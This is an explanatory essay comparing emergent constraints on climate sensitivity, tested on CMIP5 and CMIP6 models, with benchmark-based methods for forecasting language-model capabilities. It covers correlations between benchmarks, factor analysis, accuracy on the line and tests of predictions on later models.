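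Researchers still need physical knowledge to choose controlling factors that they have reason to think affect clouds. In a similar study of water vapour in the stratosphere, a straight-line fit failed under strong warming until the researchers took the logarithm of the water vapour. They had a physical reason to do this, because the amount of water vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. The test under quadrupled carbon dioxide takes place entirely inside climate models, so it would not detect a process that all the models leave out. The projected changes in temperature and stability also come from the models, uncorrected by observations.

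Unexplained relationships can still be useful leads. Hall and colleagues support publishing them, if they are clearly labelled as proposed, because publication encourages others to look for a mechanism. Researchers had already begun looking for one that links ECS to the extra belt of tropical rain.

Hall and colleagues go further and defend using some partly confirmed constraints in forecasts, because confirming a constraint may take as long as the decisions that depend on it. In its fifth assessment, published in 2013, the IPCC had to estimate when the Arctic Ocean would be nearly free of ice in September. Four features of present-day sea ice, including its volume and recent trend, correlated with that date across the models. The mechanisms were plausible, but nobody had analysed them properly, and the four features were probably related. The IPCC nevertheless selected the models that best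 matched observations on all four and concluded that a nearly ice-free September was likely before mid-century under high emissions, about two decades earlier than the average of all the models.

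## Why benchmark scores predict one another

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that a single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores across 591 models. A factor is a hidden quantity inferred from how scores vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. On human intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40 to 50 per cent.

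Observational scaling laws depend on benchmark scores predicting one another but do not explain why they do. Physics gives climate scientists a reason to expect that snow that melts readily in spring will also melt readily in a warmer century. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a score on common-sense questions should predict a score on word problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how psychologists have argued about a similar question for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson later showed that the same pattern can arise if each test uses many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

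One possible cause in language models is scale. Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together even if the tasks have nothing else in common. If scale were the only cause, scores would not correlate among models of equal scale, and benchmark scores would predict a target no better than scale does.

The tasks may also require some of the same capabilities, such as following a long chain of reasoning. In that case, the correlations should hold among models of equal size and be strongest between tasks that need the same capability. Training that improves the capability should also raise scores on tasks that need it but that the developer did not train for. This explanation would be the closest counterpart to the snow relationship, where the predictor and the target measure the same process.

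Finally, developers train on much the same internet text and copy one another's methods. A developer with an unusually good collection of textbooks might raise scores in both law and biology, although the two subjects share few skills. Such correlations would also appear among models of equal size, but they could change whenever developers changed their data or methods.

All three explanations could be partly true. More compute, for example, may raise scores by improving a general capability. But the explanations differ on which future models a fitted curve will describe.

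### Two unrelated skills

Suppose twelve models take a translation test and an arithmetic test. The two skills are unrelated, except that both improve with model size. The table gives each model's translation score followed by its arithmetic score.

| Parameters | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31, 31 | 31, 39 | 39, 31 | 39, 39 |
| 10 billion | 46, 46 | 46, 54 | 54, 46 | 54, 54 |
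| 100 billion | 61, 61 | 61, 69 | 69, 61 | 69, 69 |

Within each row, the correlation is exactly zero, because a model with a high translation score is equally likely to have a high or a low arithmetic score. Across all twelve models it is 0.90. The regression line is

arithmetic = 50 + 0.90 × (translation − 50)

This line predicts well as long as increasing size keeps improving both skills. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15 points to both averages, so a typical model with a trillion parameters should score 80 on each test. The line predicts an arithmetic score of 77 from that model's translation score, which is close to the expected 80.

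The line fails when something other than size changes one of the scores. If a developer trains an average 10-billion-parameter model on more translated books, its translation score might rise from 50 to 65. The line then predicts 64 for arithmetic, but the model still scores 50. Training aimed at a benchmark is an extreme case. If the developer added arithmetic exercises instead, the line would underestimate the model's arithmetic score. The line also doesn't help anyone choose between models of the same size. If two such models score 46 and 54 in translation, it predicts a 7-point gap in arithmetic, but the average gap is zero.

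### Separating size from capability

Real models fall somewhere between this example and a world in which every task needs the same skill. Kearns (2025) tried to separate the effect of size from the effect of capability in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford. Kearns used data on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results for open models. The data covered 19 tasks from BBH, including detecting sarcasm, identifying shapes from code and tracking objects that people swap.

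The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of each task's score against the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average fell only to 0.48, so parameter count explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. Scale could still explain more, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

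Kearns then compared three ways of extracting capabilities from scores. Factor analysis, the psychologists' method, assumes that

B = L·F + E

where B is the table of scores, F contains each model's capabilities, L shows how much each task depends on each capability, and E is error specific to each task. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used, has no error term. It therefore treats a quirk of one task, such as confusing instructions, as part of a model's capability.

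Neither method includes model size, but size affects nearly every score, so the first component or factor tends to partly reflect it. In Kearns's data, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. In a typical fit, the first principal component accounted for 76 per cent of the total variance. An S-shaped curve in parameter count explained about half the variation in that factor and that component (R² of 0.47 and 0.53, respectively).

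Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds an equation for each capability k:

F_k = w_k·log(n) + ε_k

Here n is the number of parameters, w_k is the effect of size on the capability, and ε_k is the part that size does not explain, so a model can be better at reasoning than its size would suggest. Kearns also converts each score B to ln((B − c)/(1 − B)), apart from some constants, where c is the score expected from guessing. This makes scores an S-shaped function of capabilities and keeps the task-specific errors of factor analysis.

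With these changes, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected size. But a model without the size equation gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent) on the converted scores. Converting the scores, rather than modelling size explicitly, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

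Adding size improved the fit as measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. It fell from 222,703 to 219,439. But measures of absolute fit became slightly worse. For example, the root-mean-square error of approximation, which is zero for a perfect fit, rose from 0.062 to 0.068.

Predicting held-out scores is the more important test for forecasting. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, then fitted a regression to the 80 per cent of models with the lowest scores on the missing task and used it to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent. The table gives the average squared error on the converted scale.

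| Predictor | Error on the top 20 per cent |
|---|---|
| Capabilities from the structured model | 1.156 |
| Five principal components, as in an observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of its advantage came from one task, which asks when a person could have been free to go somewhere. Without that task, the error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. A test that compares the two methods task by task suits this design better and gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns's evidence that observational scaling laws should replace principal components is therefore weak. Predictions from parameter count had a much larger error, which is better evidence that benchmark scores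 contain useful information beyond parameter count.

### Release dates and reasoning models

Later models are usually larger, but they also benefit from better data and methods. Krakauer therefore removed the trend with release date from the scores on each of five benchmarks, using the 19 models with scores on all five. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. General progress over time explains some of the correlation, but models that score well for their release date on one benchmark also tend to do so on the others.

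The correlation may have weakened once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. We would expect such a drop if developers had begun improving particular skills by means other than making models larger. But four models is a very small sample, and models from a short period may also differ less in overall ability, which lowers correlations just as holding size fixed did in the example. When Krakauer pooled all the periods, the first component still explained 93 per cent of the variance.

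Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of competing abilities hidden beneath the general one, but removing the component would produce an average of about −0.25 even without them. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to come with low ones. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative, because removing the component tends to make correlations negative.

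### Causes among capabilities

Many developers start from the same pretrained model, known as the base model, and fine-tune it, or train it further, in different ways. Comparing the resulting models holds both size and pretraining data fixed. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) compares models within groups that share a base model. It treats the base model as a common cause of every score, much as differences in clouds lie behind many predictors of ECS.

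Jin and colleagues found that three principal components explained about 97 per cent of the variance on six benchmarks across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeated the analysis for the models built on each of eight popular base models. Five groups gave nearly the same three components, but those built on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B clearly differed. An observational scaling law that uses the same components for every model can therefore misdescribe some groups. When they hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B, they reconstructed the hidden scores more accurately using data from that group alone than from the whole leaderboard. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues for scaling laws that allow for differences between model families and benchmarks.

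To look for causes, Jin and colleagues assumed that each capability depends on its own independent source of variation and on any capabilities that come before it in some unknown order. Their method has three steps:

1. Within each base model's group, separate the scores into three sources that vary as independently as possible.
2. Try different orders for the capabilities, requiring the same relationship between capabilities and benchmarks in every group. The strength of one capability's effect on another may differ between groups.
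3. Keep the order that least violates the assumption of independent sources.

A single order of capabilities, from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics, fitted four base models well. The proposed reason for placing instruction following before mathematics is that a model that misreads a question or formats its answer incorrectly will lose marks in mathematics too. But the "instruction following" capability combines scores on the mathematics benchmark with scores on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, so its connection with mathematics is hard to interpret.

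Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned four base models on IFEval and measured what else changed. The scores are percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 |

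Mathematics scores improved a little in the two Qwen models and not at all in Llama-3-8B, although the proposed causal order covers all three. Gemma was not among the four base models that fitted the order. Publicly released versions trained to follow instructions showed larger gains. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's mathematics score rose from 29 to 55 per cent. But the developers may have changed much else in the same training.

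The Llama result resembles the translation example. Its instruction-following score rose by 38 points while its mathematics score stayed the same, so a formula that relied heavily on IFEval would have wrongly predicted an improvement in mathematics. BBH would have been a safer predictor because it rose with pretraining compute and changed relatively little with fine-tuning, which suggests that it measures something developers cannot easily raise in isolation. That may be less true of recent models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when its organisers considered its benchmarks obsolete for testing newer models' reasoning and ability to act as agents.

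### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar regularity in image recognition. For *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on new images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale much like the logit, the points lay close to a straight line. R² was above 0.99 on several other image sets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.98 for satellite images from later years.

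Simple methods from before deep learning fell on the same line as modern neural networks. More training data or longer training moved a classifier along the line, much as size does in the translation example. But pretraining on a different set of photographs produced a new line for wildlife pictures, though not for satellite images, so the relationship can depend on what the models share in their training.

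Miller and colleagues showed mathematically how such a line can arise. In their simplified model, the new source changes the distance between two classes of images and the amount of random variation within each class. It also shifts the images in a direction that has nothing to do with how anyone built the classifiers. With many image features, this shift hardly affects any particular classifier, and the accuracies approximately satisfy

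Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to the corresponding point on a bell curve, α is the change in distance, and γ is the change in random variation. If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers that scored 90 and 98 per cent on the original images should score about 82 and 92 per cent on the new ones. The derivation fails if somebody chooses the new images to exploit weaknesses in the classifiers, or if pretraining has given some classifiers information about the change.

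Miller and colleagues' own experiments included an exception, in which classifiers that detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent on tissue from a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data.

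Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal deliberately in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the correct label, and added many wrong labels. Among classifiers that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse on new ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the classifiers had memorised every label. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on new data.

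The original lines may also reflect the choice of test images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the new datasets did not change the misleading clues in a way that would hurt classifiers relying on them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found groups of similar images within the test sets for which accuracy did not follow the line, even though average accuracy over all the images did. Similarly, a language benchmark's total score might rise steadily with general ability while the score on one kind of question did not. A forecast based on the total would then be too optimistic for any target that resembled those questions.

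## Climate relationships tested on the next generation of models

Each new CMIP generation lets climate scientists test an old relationship on models that were not used to find it. The test is not completely independent because, as Caldwell and colleagues point out, the newer models are modified versions of earlier ones. But inherited code should make the relationship more likely to hold, so a failure is more informative.

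### Five early constraints in CMIP5

Caldwell and colleagues ran this test on five constraints proposed before CMIP5 data were available. The table gives each predictor's correlation with ECS in the original study and in the 23 to 27 CMIP5 models with enough data.

| Predictor | Original study | CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the seasonal temperature cycle | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Tropical minus southern mid-latitude cloud cover | −0.82 | −0.60 |
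| Energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere | −0.73 | −0.22 |
| Humidity of dry subtropical air | −0.81 | −0.26 |
| Humidity of moist tropical air | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Only the difference in cloud cover passed. The seasonal cycle's correlation looks stable, but it was weak to begin with and had the opposite sign in CMIP3 (−0.36).

The two humidity predictors came from searching many latitudes and heights in CMIP3 and picking the two regions where humidity correlated most strongly with ECS. In CMIP5, the correlation disappeared from one region, while in the other it weakened and moved towards the surface. We would expect this if the search had picked out noise.

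Volodin proposed the cloud-cover constraint in 2008, after noticing that CMIP3 models with a high ECS tended to have few clouds in the tropics and many in the southern mid-latitudes. The suggested reason was that whatever reduces cloud cover towards the warm equator will also reduce it as the planet warms. Caldwell and colleagues found this dubious because the large-scale circulation also affects where clouds form, but the constraint still did better than the others on new models. It passed again in CMIP6, although the share of the variation in ECS that it explains (R²) has fallen from 0.67 in CMIP3 to 0.38 in CMIP5 and 0.18 in CMIP6.

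### Eleven constraints in CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues ran a larger test on CMIP6, using 11 constraints published before those models' results were available. They chose these 11 because their software could already calculate them, so they did not favour the most promising ones. All but one concern clouds, directly or indirectly.

They fitted each relationship to the CMIP5 models and again to the CMIP6 models. This test is lenient because a relationship could pass even if the fitted line differed between the two sets of models. The table shows seven of the results.

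| Predictor | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | p in CMIP5 | p in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brient and Schneider's low-cloud reflection | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.036 |
| Cox and colleagues' temperature variability, Ψ | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.54 |
| Extra belt of tropical rain | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| Match between simulated and observed humidity | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Tropical minus southern mid-latitude cloud cover | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
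| Sum of two measures of air mixing | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Seasonal change in subtropical low cloud | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.0001 |

Eight of the 11 predictors had a p-value below 0.05 in CMIP5, but only five did in CMIP6. R² fell for every predictor except the last one in the table. For the humidity match, R² fell only slightly, but the slope changed from positive to negative, which R² does not show.

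A constraint can be statistically significant and still do little to narrow the estimate. Brient and Schneider's predictor remained significant in CMIP6, but with an R² of 0.12, even a perfect satellite measurement would reduce the standard deviation of ECS by only about 6 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in CMIP5. The constraint's ECS estimate rose from 3.7 ± 0.6 K in CMIP5 to 4.3 ± 1.1 K in CMIP6 (two-in-three probability ranges).

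On average across the 11 constraints, the two-in-three range widened by 51 per cent. Most of this widening would have happened even if the relationships had stayed as strong, because ECS varies more among the CMIP6 models. Dividing each published range by √(1 − R²) gives a rough estimate of the spread before the constraint is applied, and this spread is on average about 40 per cent larger in CMIP6.

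The central estimates of the Earth's climate sensitivity also rose by an average of 12 per cent, from about 3.5 to 3.9 K. The observations were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from switching to newer models.

### The relationship that improved

In 2015, Zhai, Jiang and Su proposed the last predictor in the table. It measures how much low cloud over subtropical oceans changes as the sea warms and cools with the seasons. It was one of the four constraints that Caldwell and colleagues rated credible.

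Schlund and colleagues first fitted the constraint to the CMIP5 models from the original study, except one for which they had no data, and found an R² of 0.38. When they added 11 other CMIP5 models, the R² fell to 0.05. But in CMIP6 it was 0.62, higher than for any other constraint in either generation.

The 11 added models came from only six modelling centres, five of which supplied two each. Models from a few centres were therefore enough to make the relationship almost disappear. Caldwell and colleagues saw a similar effect with another low-cloud predictor, whose correlation with ECS weakened from −0.63 to −0.29 when they included models that had failed an accuracy check.

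Large swings like these are normal in small samples. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 95% of samples of 25 independent models would give an R² between about 0.02 and 0.56. The CMIP5 result was therefore weak evidence against the constraint. Sampling variation also means that the CMIP6 result, as the best of 11, probably exaggerates the constraint's strength.

### Why most relationships weakened

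Schlund and colleagues suggest several reasons for the general decline. Some of the original relationships may have been coincidences, which are more likely with few models to compare. Or the relationships may have been real in CMIP5, but newer models may differ in ECS for additional reasons the old predictors do not measure.

Coincidence is unlikely to explain all 11 constraints. If none of the predictors were related to ECS, we would expect fewer than one of them to have a p-value below 0.05 in CMIP6, but five did. Ten of the 11 also kept the same sign. This evidence is weaker than 11 separate experiments would provide, because both the predictors and the models overlap. But Schlund and colleagues reasonably conclude that at least a few of the constraints still have some skill.

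*Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) also provides direct evidence of a new source of variation. It compared the feedbacks in 28 CMIP5 and 27 CMIP6 models. Nine of the newer models had a higher ECS than any of the older ones. The average feedback from low clouds rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree. Most of the change was outside the tropics, with a large increase around 40° S.

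A likely cause is that these clouds start with more liquid and less ice in many CMIP6 models. As the planet warms, there is less ice to turn into bright liquid droplets, so this brightening offsets less of the warming. A predictor based on tropical clouds would not capture this difference.

A new source of variation can weaken a relationship without changing the process behind it. Suppose ECS has a variance of 1 K² across a set of models, and tropical clouds account for 0.4 K² of it. A perfect measure of those clouds would have an R² of 0.4 with ECS. If the next generation adds another 1 K² of variance from clouds over the Southern Ocean, the R² falls to 0.2, although the tropical clouds behave as before.

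A 40 per cent increase in the spread of ECS roughly doubles its variance, so the R² of an otherwise intact relationship should have fallen by about half. The R² fell by about that much for the predictors based on cloud cover and on the sum of mixing measures, and somewhat further for low-cloud reflection. For temperature variability and the extra rain belt, it fell almost to zero. The added variation could explain only part of that decline, which suggests that these two relationships were either partly coincidental or depended on something that changed between the generations.

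The average ECS rose between CMIP5 and CMIP6, but the predictors did not change systematically. On a scatter plot, the newer models therefore lie mostly above the older ones instead of farther along the same line. The predictors did not capture whatever raised ECS. This leaves open whether they were ever related to ECS, because an unrelated predictor would also have failed to capture the rise.

Researchers disagree about whether the rise in average ECS could be due to chance. Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution in recent coupled model ensembles*, simulated 100,000 random sets of 25 models based on the CMIP5 average. Fewer than 2 per cent had an average ECS as high as in CMIP6. Zelinka and colleagues, however, found that the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They averaged the models from each centre before running their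 test, whereas Flynn and Mauritsen counted every model separately, which overstates the evidence if models from the same centre are similar. The two studies also used somewhat different models. Both teams traced the higher sensitivities largely to clouds outside the tropics, and the evidence for that does not depend on whether the average rose by chance. Even after averaging by centre, Zelinka and colleagues found a significant change in how much low cloud cover outside the tropics responds to warming (p = 0.01).

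Lutsko (2020), in *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?*, looked at where the relationships had weakened. Lutsko divided the globe into 5° by 5° boxes and measured how clouds in each box responded to the local temperature. In 18 CMIP5 models, this response correlated with ECS in several places, most strongly in the north-east Pacific around Hawaii. In CMIP6 these correlations disappeared, apart from hints of one over the Southern Ocean.

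Lutsko suggests that CMIP6 may contain two kinds of high-sensitivity model, one in which subtropical clouds cause the extra warming and another in which Southern Ocean clouds do. A predictor based on either region would then be misleadingly low for half of the sensitive models. This conjecture would explain why a constraint could fail even though the clouds it measures still affect climate sensitivity.

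Comparing each predictor with the feedback it is supposed to measure would better separate coincidence from new cloud physics. If a tropical cloud predictor still tracked the tropical cloud feedback in CMIP6, its weaker correlation with ECS would reflect added variation elsewhere. If it did not, the original explanation would be doubtful. Relationships with individual feedbacks can hold across many models. *Extratropical shortwave cloud feedbacks in the context of the global circulation* reports that, across 57 models, the cloud feedback over the Southern Ocean could be predicted from how the amount of liquid water in clouds responds to surface temperature and moisture inflow.

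Schlund and colleagues likewise recommend treating most of these constraints as estimates of one process and using several predictors together to estimate ECS.

Caldwell and colleagues' earlier verdicts were of limited help in predicting which constraints would pass the CMIP6 test. Two of the three tested constraints they had rated credible passed, with p-values below 0.05. Both of the tested constraints they had rejected, which were closely related measures of air mixing, also passed. Only one of the five without a firm verdict did. Ten constraints are too few to judge the method, but a check on the physical explanation evidently cannot replace a test on new models.

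### What went wrong with temperature variability

The constraint based on temperature variability is the best case for learning why a relationship failed, because it came with an explicit theory. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), including all three researchers who proposed the original constraint, examined its assumptions one by one.

In the theory, ECS is proportional to Ψ divided by σ_Q, the size of the random energy input. Ψ can predict ECS by itself only if σ_Q is unrelated to ECS. That was true of the 15 CMIP5 models in the study (r = −0.09). But among 33 CMIP6 models, those with a higher ECS tended to have a smaller σ_Q (r = −0.58).

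For example, a model with an ECS of 3 K and a σ_Q of 0.5 has the same Ψ as one with an ECS of 5 K and a σ_Q of 0.3, if the forcing from carbon dioxide is the same in both. The second model's smaller random input exactly offsets its greater sensitivity, so nobody could tell from their temperature records which one would warm more.

When Williamson and colleagues used Ψ/σ_Q as the predictor, they found a strong correlation with ECS in both generations (p < 0.001). They conclude that the theory still works and that only the assumption about σ_Q failed.

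The restored correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. They could not observe σ_Q directly, so they calculated it for each model by rearranging the theory's formula for σ_T, the standard deviation of temperature:

σ_Q = σ_T · √(2λC)

They took the heat capacity C and the heat loss per degree λ from the simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, which also provides ECS. Since Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α), where α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next, dividing by σ_Q cancels σ_T and leaves

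Ψ/σ_Q = 1 / √(2λC · (−ln α))

ECS is F/λ, so λ now appears in both the predictor and the target, and some correlation between them is inevitable. For the same reason, the negative correlation between σ_Q and ECS in CMIP6 is partly a restatement of the original failure, in which temperatures in the more sensitive models varied less than the theory predicted.

The repair also cannot produce an estimate for the real climate. Calculating the Earth's σ_Q this way requires knowing λ, and if λ were known, there would be little need for the constraint. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that σ_Q seems unobservable, but hope to find a measurable substitute. They do not know why σ_Q became related to ECS, but suggest that it may include fast cloud responses, which vary more in the newer models.

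The study also showed how much the original correlation depends on chance. Modelling groups often repeat a simulation of the past from slightly different starting conditions, which changes the sequence of warm and cold years. Williamson and colleagues randomly picked one run per model, 1,000 times. With the same 15 CMIP5 models, the correlation between Ψ and ECS ranged from 0.14 to 0.82. In CMIP6 it averaged 0.18, lower than the 0.31 they had found with the standard choice of runs.

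### Relationships that held up

Thackeray and colleagues found that the snow relationship, in which the predictor and the target are nearly the same process, was as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier models. Constraints on rainfall give mixed support to the idea that this similarity is why a relationship holds up in new models. One constraint uses how much the heaviest tropical rain strengthens in warmer months to predict how much it will strengthen under long-term warming. Its correlation was 0.75 in CMIP5 and 0.73 in CMIP6.

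Another rainfall constraint also compares a quantity with its own future value, in this case how rainfall on the wettest day of the year responds to warming. Its correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.38 in the newer models, perhaps partly because it averages over rainy regions with very different climates. The newer models also differed less in their extreme rain, which left less variation for the predictor to explain. The correlation for a third constraint, which linked rain over the western Pacific to the future Indian monsoon, fell from 0.56 to 0.03. A fourth, which linked global rainfall to local extremes, weakened across most of the tropics.

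Constraints based on past warming are more relevant to climate sensitivity. They usually predict the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled. Doubling takes about 70 years, so the transient response is smaller than ECS and closer to the gradual warming now under way.

The predictor is usually the warming since about 1970. Flynn and Mauritsen explain that greenhouse gases caused most of this warming, while the cooling effect of air pollution changed only slightly. Earlier decades are less useful because pollution offset an uncertain share of the warming. Many CMIP6 models warmed too little in the middle of the 20th century, which suggests that pollution has too strong a cooling effect in these models. A model can therefore have high sensitivity and still show modest warming over the whole century.

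According to Schlund and colleagues, Tokarska and colleagues tested a constraint of this kind in 2020 and obtained similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6. Their work also suggested that the most sensitive CMIP6 models may overestimate future warming. Nijsse, Cox and Williamson published a related constraint the same year. A 2024 paper by Williamson and colleagues describes both constraints as likely to be more robust than most, though Nijsse and Cox are also among its authors.

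There is good reason to expect these constraints to hold when cloud physics changes, because a stronger feedback over the Southern Ocean in a new model should affect both past and future warming. The model can then move along the line relating the two instead of away from it. Temperature variability also reflects all the feedbacks together, but it depends on the size of random inputs that nobody can measure, whereas the warming trend is mainly a response to greenhouse gases, whose concentrations are well known.

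Past warming is still an imperfect predictor. Natural swings lasting a decade or more can raise or lower the observed trend, and estimates of the effect of pollution could be wrong. Some feedbacks may also strengthen only after many decades, in which case the warming so far would provide little evidence about them. This is a greater problem for estimates of ECS than of the transient response. CMIP7 will make it possible to test these constraints on models that neither 2020 study used.

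## Capability predictions tested on later AI models

AI researchers can often check a prediction within months, when a developer releases a stronger model. Their tests are also stricter in one respect, because most studies fit a formula to older or weaker models, then measure its error in percentage points on the others without refitting it. Schlund and colleagues refitted each climate relationship to the newer climate models.

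### From weaker models to stronger ones

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones, trained with up to 75 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. The hardest targets were four tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. When fitted to models that did only slightly better than chance on these tasks, the curves often predicted where scores would rise suddenly. Their squared errors were much smaller than those of curves based on training compute.

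They also predicted how well models work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. On each of two agent benchmarks, they held out the top tenth of the models and predicted their scores from the rest, which scored at least 10 points lower. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but three predictions, two of them for GPT-4, are too few to give a good estimate of the typical error.

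The registered predictions of May 2024 are better evidence. The largest of the 20 newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, was trained with more than 400 times the compute of the largest model in the original fit. The formulas for the abilities that appear suddenly predicted the new models' performance well. The formula for mathematical word problems was somewhat off when the models answered directly, but still more accurate than one based on compute. At least four of the eight new families were updated versions of families in the original collection, such as Gemma-2 and Qwen2, so this test shares a weakness with the tests on new climate models.

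All of these models are now old, and even the 20 new ones came out before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. The benchmarks used as predictors have also become less useful. GPT-4 already scored about 96 per cent on ARC-C and 95 per cent on HellaSwag, so a much stronger model could gain only a few points on either. The registered formulas would therefore give nearly the same predictions for that model as for GPT-4, whatever the true relationship between its abilities.

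### Totals and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports an earlier test on 36 model sizes from 11 designs. The researchers predicted scores from "scaled compute", the compute that would produce a model's estimated loss if its developer had balanced model size and training data optimally. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller models' results, then compared it with the larger models' results, which they had left out of the fit.

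Predictions of total scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, had an average error of 6 percentage points when extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, and larger errors when extrapolated further. Scores on single tasks were less predictable. More than half of the tasks had an error below 10 per cent, but some had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks.

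Totals are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If a formula misses by about 15 points on each of 20 tasks, and the errors are independent, it should miss the average by about 3 points. This helps with predicting how strong the next model will be in general, but less with predicting one dangerous capability, which is more like a single task.

Combining benchmarks also improves predictions. Ho and colleagues' combined capability score predicted METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Many of these comparisons use only a few models, so the figures for individual benchmarks are rough.

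None of these methods works well before models have made some progress on the target. Epoch AI found that scores near the bottom of the S-shaped curve gave little indication of when the steep part would begin. Ruan and colleagues left two newer benchmarks out of a later test because existing models' performance on them was still trivial. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason, in which case it would underestimate how quickly models will improve on them.

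### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared several predictors before making a forecast. They split 38 models into four groups by release date, then repeatedly fitted each method to all the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. The root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 6.8 percentage points for the first principal component of the other benchmark scores and 8.0 for Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. It was 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

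In these tests, the new models' benchmark scores or ratings were already known. A model that does not exist yet has neither, so Pimpale and colleagues also tested methods that start from compute or a date. Some of these methods predict the target score directly, while others first estimate the principal component or the Elo rating. The table gives their errors, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

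| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
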